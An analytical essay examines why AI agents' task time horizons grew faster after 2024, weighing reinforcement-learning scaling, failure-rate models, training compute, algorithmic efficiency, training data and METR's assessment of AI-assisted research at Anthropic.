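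Next, the software adjusts the model to make the text of the right solutions slightly more likely and the text of the wrong ones slightly less likely. The updated model then tries another batch, and the cycle repeats about 7,400 times in the study's longest run. Over many cycles, a useful habit, such as checking an intermediate result, becomes more common because it turns up more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. This works even though the score doesn't identify which step was good, and nobody has to show the model how to solve a problem.

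If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they ignored sets of solutions with identical scores and permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

When an agent trains on software tasks, each attempt is a long series of commands, and the program scores the finished work.

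### Why fewer errors should lengthen the horizon

A simple model connects errors to time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of fatally going wrong in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. If that failure rate is λ, the chance of finishing a task of length t is:

p = e^(−λt)

Setting p to one half gives:

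50% horizon = ln 2 / λ

An agent with a failure rate of 1% a minute has a horizon of 69 minutes. Halving the rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 139 minutes. RL could lower the rate by making mistakes rarer, or by teaching the agent to notice and repair them, since a repaired mistake doesn't end the attempt.

Under the model's constant failure rate, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). METR measured horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, and the ratio later reached about 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 14 for Opus 4.6. All of these are above 3.1, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate allows.

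The model was also wrong about people. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, only 0.4% of attempts should succeed at 12 hours, which is eight times as long. (The essay gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

By February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that failure rates fall as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve can be written with h as the 50% horizon:

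p = e^(−ln 2 × (t / h)^k)

This is the constant-failure-rate model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the failure rate declines during the task. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for the agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the ratio between the two horizons is 6.6, which is near most of METR's values but well below 11 or 14. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than Hamilton's.

With the correction, the same reduction in errors lengthens the horizon more. If k is 0.6, halving the failure rate at every point in a task makes the horizon 3.2 times as long. For the horizon to grow 3.3x a year, agents must then halve their failure rates each year. For it to grow 10x, they must cut them to a quarter each year.

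The failure rate can decline during a task even if agents don't recover well from mistakes. Some tasks are easier per minute than others, and an agent still on course after several hours is probably working on an easy one. Ord also reports that k hardly changed as models improved. Newer agents fail less at all stages of a task, with no sign of extra improvement late in long ones.

### What happens when developers add RL computing

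OpenAI published the first well-known RL curve when it announced o1. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates from the chart that RL computing rose about 100-fold while the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from roughly 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering both o1 and o3, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computing. When computing is plotted on a logarithmic scale, both sets of points lie close to a straight line, with no obvious levelling off.

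DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published more about its methods. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that accuracy in DeepSeek's R1 paper rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps. These early curves show that more RL helped, but each comes from a company's account of its own successful model, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its o1 chart.

Khatri and colleagues ran a more systematic study, using more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 53,000 maths problems. The researchers called their final method ScaleRL. Its longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and performance followed an S-shaped curve:

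R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-back problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the amount of RL computing used. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the rest.

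Gains level off on this curve. A run that has used C_mid of computing has made half of its eventual gain. In one set of the study's fits, B was about 2, so doubling the computing brings the run to 80% of that gain, doubling it again brings it to 94%, and soon even a tenfold increase adds almost nothing.

However, the curve describes one model trained repeatedly on the same problems. In a comparison of methods, ScaleRL's ceiling on the 8-billion-parameter model was 61%. A much larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the method from 52% to 61%, but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements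 were in place.

This could explain why OpenAI's gains continued over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computing, when those from a single ScaleRL run would have leveled off much sooner. OpenAI may have added problems to train on and improved its models and methods as it scaled up. If so, some of the gains that appear on its charts to come from more RL computing came from those other changes.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiments on dividing computing between pretraining and RL in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly.

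The study used from about 10^16 to 10^20 calculations for RL. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points until performance approached its limit. Results levelled off when strong models neared the top score on the easier puzzles. Models with more pretraining started RL at a higher level and generally improved faster, and the researchers found the same pattern in maths with a 1-billion-parameter model.

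RL clearly raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, which is what METR's horizon measures. But for the larger models, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed barely changed. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes made a correct move more likely when the model had almost never chosen it before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

Other results from the chess models give less support to the idea that RL lengthens horizons. After RL, the models considered more alternatives but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Chess puzzles are very different from software projects, so these results only hint that RL makes each step more reliable before it improves long-range planning.

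| Experiment | RL computing covered | Shape of the gains | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | About 100x | Straight line on a log scale | None visible |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3 together | About 10,000x | Roughly straight on a log scale | None visible up to 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training steps of one model | Roughly straight on a log scale | None reported by Epoch AI |
| ScaleRL | Up to 100,000 chip-hours | S-curve | Yes, at a ceiling that depends on model, data and method |
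| Chess models | 10^16 to 10^20 calculations | Straight on a log scale at first | Yes, near the top score on easier puzzles |

### How much capability RL computing buys

Ord reads the o1 charts as showing that scaling up RL computing improves performance less than scaling up reasoning by the same factor. Letting the model reason about 100 times as long raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for RL was half as steep, so the same gain from RL would take 10,000 times as much computing. A tenfold increase in RL raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference. He estimates that matching one of the big steps between GPT generations would take a million times as much RL.

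Ord checked the estimate against later models. OpenAI said o3 had used 10 times as much training compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as predicted. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The second comparison supports the estimate only if GPT-5 had 10 times as much RL training as o3, but Ord inferred that figure from the same comparison.

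The ScaleRL and chess results suggest that the amount of RL needed to match a given gain from inference is not fixed. A larger model reached the same performance with much less RL, and more pretraining increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The estimate also depends mostly on competition mathematics results from one company. It is still useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because RL would be far less efficient than inference even if the 10,000 figure were off by a factor of ten.

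GPT-5's cost curve on METR's tasks can be used to estimate roughly how much RL growth extends task length. Spending 25 times as much on inference extended task length 2.7-fold, so a threefold increase would extend it about 1.4-fold, and a tenfold increase in RL should do the same. If RL grows 10x every four months, it extends task length nearly threefold a year. Multiplied by the 3.3x growth from other causes, that gives a little over 9x a year. If RL grows 10x a year instead, the total is only about 4.6x.

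The result is close to METR's fast rate, but it combines two rough relationships, and the older causes of growth may have weakened. METR's measurements suggest that RL had a larger effect than expected. Between o1-preview and o3, the horizon on TH1 rose from 22 to 94 minutes in seven months. The old trend would have doubled it, which leaves a further factor of about 2.1 to explain. The expected factor from a tenfold increase in RL is only 1.4. Some of the difference could come from better methods, or from additional RL between o1-preview and the full o1.

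### The catch-up argument

Developers could increase RL 10x within months because they had started with so little. In a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions and billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes only three tenfold increases.

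Scaling up RL adds more to total training compute when RL is already large compared with pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9%. If RL already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

The time until RL matches pretraining, known as parity, depends on the starting share s and the annual growth factor of RL, g:

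years to parity = ln(1 / s) / ln(g / 4)

The 4 comes from assuming that pretraining compute grows 4x a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for training compute overall. The starting shares below are also assumptions. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows 10x every four months, g is 1,000 and RL grows 250-fold relative to pretraining each year, closing the 100-fold gap in 10 months. If RL compute grows 10x a year, it grows only 2.5-fold relative to pretraining each year and takes five years to close the gap.

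| RL at the start, as a share of pretraining | RL grows 10x every 4 months | 10x every 6 months | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 months | 26 months | 7.5 years |
| 1% | 10 months | 17 months | 5 years |
| 4% | 7 months | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 3.5 months | 6 months | 1.8 years |

The growth rate of RL matters much more than the starting share. The clearest evidence for the fastest rate is o3, which OpenAI released four months after o1. Khatri and colleagues report a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Two such jumps don't establish a steady rate, but the gap couldn't have lasted long if developers kept making them.

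At parity, growth in RL compute would fall from 1,000x a year to about 4x, in line with the whole training budget. On the rough conversion to task length above, RL's contribution to horizon growth would fall from nearly 3x a year to about 1.2x, and total growth from a little over 9x to about 4x. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts this slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of compute spending. RL would then have produced a one-off gain spread over a year or two.

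Developers may have reason to slow the growth of RL before it uses as much computing as pretraining. Shen and colleagues used their fitted curves to find the best way to split a fixed computing budget between the two. The best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. At a 25% share, RL uses a third as much computing as pretraining. A developer that started at 1% would reach that level in about eight months at the fastest growth rate. But these budgets went up to only 10^21 calculations, while the largest training runs use more than 10^26, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

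*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of training in which the best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls. Pretraining gets the largest share when all stages compete for the same computing. Both studies suggest that parity is a convenient marker for the end of rapid RL growth, but neither provides evidence that it is the best place to stop.

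### Has RL caught up with pretraining?

Developers have disclosed few figures, and most estimates concern models from 2025.

| Model or company | RL as a share of pretraining computing | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Nvidia's chip-hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | DeepSeek's chip-hours, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
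| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About 100% | xAI's launch chart, as read by Ord |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, October 2025 | Somewhat below 100% | Ord's judgement |

The low figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are poor guides to the leading companies. Both first trained their models on worked solutions, many written by other companies' reasoning models, so the models needed less RL. The two DeepSeek figures don't show growth over time, because they cover different versions of the model and the higher one is an outside estimate of the number of calculations.

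Grok 4 is the best evidence that RL has caught up with pretraining in computing use at any company. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the model's RL used about as much computing as its pretraining. Three months later, Ord wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were "probably not far off". If their RL was then using half as much computing as pretraining, growth of even 10x a year would have made the two equal by about July 2026.

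Convergence at the leading companies is therefore likely by the second half of 2026, though the figures for three of the four are an outsider's judgement. The date also depends on whether convergence is defined by chip time or by number of calculations, because Shen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of calculations can take very different amounts of time in pretraining and RL. A company could use equal chip time for both while RL still did far fewer calculations than pretraining.

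METR's published rates are not yet enough to confirm a slowdown. The November 2026 doubling time of 110 days is based on models released since 2024, most of which came out before reinforcement learning had caught up at most companies.

### How RL could stay productive after parity

The catch-up argument implies that the growth of RL computing is limited, but gains from RL also depend on how a developer uses that computing. The ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments applied to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A developer that keeps adding training environments (tasks, with the software to run and score them) might keep raising the ceiling.

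Epoch AI warns that developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough hard and varied problems for reinforcement learning (RL). They may also have to run many experiments to learn which problems and rewards work, so a successful training run can be a small part of the real cost. In *Scaling reinforcement learning*, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis expects RL on checkable work to produce agents coherent enough for more complex computer tasks, but it also reports new infrastructure bottlenecks.

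Longer tasks are also harder to train on, because an agent that never succeeds gets no useful signal. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and makes 16 attempts at an eight-hour task. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 0.4% of the time, so all 16 attempts would fail in 94% of cases. With a k of 0.6, it would succeed 9% of the time, and all 16 would fail in only 22% of cases. The declining failure rates that Hamilton found therefore make RL on tasks well beyond the current horizon much more practical. As the horizon grows, tasks that were once too hard start to give a useful signal.

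Each attempt at a longer task still takes more computing power and produces only one score. Developers would need to use more of it for the same number of training signals, or extract more signals from each attempt.

New methods can reduce how much work agents have to generate during reinforcement learning (RL). *PivotRL* (2026) describes training that starts from existing records of agents' work instead of having the agent carry out every task from beginning to end. On coding tasks, the method achieved accuracy competitive with full RL while generating a quarter as many turns. Nvidia used it for one of its Nemotron 3 models. A fourfold reduction in computing would help as much as a year of growth in the total training budget, although fewer turns don't necessarily reduce total computing by the same factor.

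Developers can also divide attempts among problems more efficiently. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that runs with only a few training steps should sample more problems, while longer runs should use more attempts per problem. The best number of attempts per problem eventually stops rising, at a level that depends on the model, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. Such advice helps developers get better results from a given budget, but most of the gain is one-time.

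Better pretrained models are a more durable source of gains, because in both the chess and ScaleRL experiments, stronger starting models gained more from RL. Growth in pretraining would therefore raise the return on RL even after the two stages grew at the same pace. Epoch AI also acknowledges that new data and algorithms, rather than the rapid increase in computing, may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, equal growth in the two stages would slow horizon growth much less than the fall from 9x to 4x a year suggests.

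## Estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Faster growth in pretraining could have lengthened task horizons both directly and through RL, because stronger pretrained models gain more from RL. This could explain the faster rate only if training compute or algorithmic efficiency has grown faster since 2024 than it did before.

### Training compute before and after 2024

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. For AI models of all kinds, it estimates growth of 4.4x a year since 2010. It reports no change in 2024, but it fits one rate to the whole period since 2020, which could hide a modest change.

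That series follows the largest training runs, but the largest models haven't always been the best. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times as much. One of those models was o3, whose time horizon on TH1.1 was 35 times GPT-4's.

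GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Each previous GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing that pattern would have taken 10^27 calculations of pretraining. Epoch AI explains the break with a rough illustration in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on later training. With new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of later training could match that performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

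The final training run is only part of a developer's research spending, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

Growth in chip supply slowed over the same period. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their compute faster than the world total grew, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, but they can't keep increasing their share indefinitely. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's speed-up, according to a summary by Globaïa.

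Training compute therefore grew at a steady rate for the largest runs and much more slowly for most of the best models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither pattern could by itself have made horizons grow faster.

### A model that links horizon growth to compute growth

Compute could still have caused most of the older 3x growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which it does. They start from the assumption that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

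Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second assumption comes from economic models of research, in which progress depends on resources and on how hard new ideas are to find. Here the resource is E, the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − n) × E^m

The exponent m sets how much extra experiments help, and n sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^m / A^n. If efficiency grows too slowly to keep up with experiments, this ratio rises and efficiency speeds up. If it grows too fast, the ratio falls and efficiency slows down. It settles at:

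growth of A = (m / n) × growth of E

Growth here means the slope on a logarithmic scale, so 9x a year is twice the growth of 3x a year. Experimental compute has been increasing so fast that the adjustment should take only months.

The last quantity is γ, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. Since effective compute is A times C, its growth is the sum of theirs:

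growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, R. Substituting for the growth of A gives the main result:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + m / n) × growth of R

Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate γ at 0.454, which means that doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for m / n at OpenAI. These values make the constant of proportionality 0.89, so research compute growing 4x a year would lengthen horizons 3.4x a year, which is almost exactly METR's long-run rate.

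The model leaves research labour out of the second equation, so it excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress speeds up without more hardware. Including human labour changes the result little. When the researchers added OpenAI's staff, which had grown 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not make the same calculation for AI labour.

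The derivation requires γ to be constant, which the researchers tested on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share training methods but differ in compute, so differences in their horizons should come from compute alone. The researchers measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and also estimated horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted both families well (R² = 0.906), though the line flattened for the largest models. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the models had different ratios of text to parameters and therefore used compute with different efficiency. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

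The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, neither of which consists of reasoning models. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better still (R² = 0.972).

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In this forecast, AI can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If compute has diminishing returns, even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast.

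The estimated delay assumes that the horizon grows at the old rate until compute growth slows. The 80% horizon was 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If it kept growing about 8x a year, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in mid-2028, leaving little time for the slowdown to delay it.

Limits on the length of training runs could also slow compute growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, after which lengthening them would no longer make economic sense. Developers would then need more chips to keep compute growing as fast.

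### Testing the model on the faster growth

With a constant of 0.89, horizon growth of 10x a year requires research compute to grow 13x to 14x a year. The researchers also compared OpenAI's compute and horizons directly and found that they grew at nearly equal rates from 2018 to 2025. That finding would lower the required compute growth to about 10x a year.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 1.8x from 2024 to 2025, according to press reports of company projections. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, which is Epoch AI's average for AI chips since 2023, OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.7x. The model would then predict horizon growth of 2.4x to 2.7x. Even if the compute estimate were doubled to 5.4x, the prediction would still be far below 10x.

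The constant must therefore have changed, or the model is missing something. A single lucky discovery cannot explain two years of fast growth. It would raise A suddenly, but in the second equation a higher A makes further improvements harder to find, so growth would then fall below its usual rate for some months until experiments caught up.

The γ value of 0.454 comes from models without reasoning training. γ may have risen because RL, while it was still a small part of training, lengthened horizons more per unit of compute than pretraining does. If so, γ should fall again as RL takes up more of the budget.

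AI systems may also have become a useful research input, which the model excludes. Efficiency would then grow faster at the same level of experimental compute. Developers may have learned more from each experiment, or moved compute from large pretraining runs to experiments on RL, where it produced more progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also rearranged their equation to estimate efficiency growth from METR's horizons:

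growth of A = (growth of Y / γ) − growth of C

Over 2019 to 2025 this gave about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x. If γ is still 0.454 and training compute grows 5x a year, horizon growth of 10x a year implies efficiency growth of about 32x. If training compute grows only 1.6x a year, the highest rate consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for the best models, the implied efficiency growth is about 100x. So if better methods and data account for the whole change, their effect must have increased greatly since 2024.

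### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They measure how much capability has risen, subtract the gain expected from additional compute, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. The estimates vary widely depending on how researchers measure capability and subtract the effect of compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability, measured by how well a model predicts text, fell about 3x a year, or halved every eight months. This became the standard figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2x to 6x, citing a study from 2024. But the statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods and data at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued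 that because of this assumption, efficiency could really have grown up to nine times more slowly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark results instead, combined into the capability score on which the ECI is based. Their equation for a model's capability is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute with the same methods and data, and b is the quality of those methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which only compute varied. They calculated b for the best models and measured how fast it rose. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the efficiency gain is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

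The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k, which measures how much compute contributes to capability. When k is lower, more of the observed progress must come from better methods, and matching each improvement would take more compute. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives an estimate of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20x. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Across the model families, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year.

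Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was 57x.

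The rates at individual levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x, and some were based on only two or three models. A commenter argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had driven the results, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher removed both models, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the rates were too high, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference.

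Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once a leading model exists, other developers know that the capability is possible and can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance using 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A developer building the best model has no better model to copy, so Scher's figures are weak evidence of how fast METR's frontier should move.

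| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x, recalculated later |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5x | 2x–37x |
| Ho and colleagues | Best benchmark scores | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 2x–30,000x between score levels |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57x | As above |

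Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and puts the current rate of efficiency growth at about 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but calls this a guess that might change from one day to the next. The 3x estimate and the later, higher ones differ in method as much as in period, so comparing them doesn't show that efficiency growth sped up.

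Applying one method to both periods is more informative. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If k was 0.168 throughout and compute grew 5x a year, efficiency growth rose from about 1.6x to 12x a year. But this calculation only converts the faster rise in capability into units of compute, so it also counts as efficiency anything else that raised scores, such as longer reasoning at inference or training aimed at the benchmarks.

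### Gains that depend on scale

Efficiency growth could be fast because researchers keep finding new methods, or because a few old methods work better as models get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models by removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

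The biggest exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, at several sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

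A second change also became more valuable as training budgets grew. Around 2022, developers learned to train large models on more text relative to their size, which the researchers estimate improved efficiency a further 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency since 2012 that the researchers could reconstruct. The reconstructed gain was about 3,400-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

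These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's review, the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with up to 10^23. A small error in either slope would greatly change the estimate of the transformer's advantage.

If the result is right, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. When successive transformers of the same design are trained with more and more compute, their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, but not at all if measured against an earlier transformer.

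Scale-dependent methods are a poor explanation for the change in 2024, because they add efficiency only as training compute grows, and most of the best models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 used little more compute than GPT-4 did. The contribution of these methods should have shrunk in those years. However, Gundlach and colleagues considered no methods later than 2023, and they point out that RL could have scale-dependent effects of its own.

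### Better and costlier training data

Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with synthetic text written by other models to teach the skills developers want.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better methods by combining publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the newest had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. At 10^19 calculations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold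 over the six years, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

The combined gain was only 1.57x a year, about half the usual estimate of 3x. Small experiments don't measure gains that appear only at scale, and many improvements in methods matter because they keep very large training runs from failing. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They did not test synthetic data or RL.

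Data is a more plausible cause of the faster growth than scale-dependent methods, because it can improve a model without more training compute. Epoch AI's review favors it as an explanation of recent progress for this reason. Data suppliers have also grown quickly. Surge AI, for example, has had annual revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL environments.

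Estimates of algorithmic efficiency exclude spending on training data. If a developer pays experts $100 million to write training tasks and then reaches the same capability with half the compute, measured efficiency doubles even if the total cost has risen. Part of the apparent efficiency gain since 2024 may therefore come from higher spending on data, which, like other spending, can't keep multiplying.

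Filtering has a limit too, because developers select from a nearly fixed stock of web text. New tasks and synthetic data could yield gains for longer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

### How much reasoning training could explain

Most efficiency estimates mainly measure pretraining, because developers publish too little about the compute they use afterwards. The few figures for later training are rough. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3x a year without explaining it. Epoch AI's review cites one study, which estimated that the shift to early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as using 10 times the training compute would have.

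With Whitfill and colleagues' value of γ, a tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold, or 1.5 doublings. Two years of growth at 10x a year instead of 3.3x add 3.2 doublings, so a tenfold gain from the first reasoning models could account for a little under half of the extra growth. Accounting for all of it would take about 130 times the effective compute that the older trend would have supplied.

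That share could be too low, since RL may lengthen horizons on METR's software tasks more than the same gain from pretraining would. It could also be too high, because part of the tenfold gain comes from longer answers that take more compute. Either way, it is a one-time gain from adopting a new kind of training. The remaining doublings would have to come from later improvements in RL and data, and nobody outside the companies has enough compute figures to estimate the rate of those improvements.

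## Data from inside AI companies

Of the possible causes, AI help with AI research is the hardest to measure from outside, because only the companies have records of their experiments, staff time and unreleased models. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data, and OpenAI and Google published how often AI agents succeeded at the companies' own work. METR concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of AI. At OpenAI and Google, however, agents still often failed at short pieces of real work.

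### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the analysis.

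*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency, and records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

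METR took its main measurement from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the method. Few results link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with scores on the public index, but the ratio of two slopes on AECI can be compared with the same ratio on the public index.

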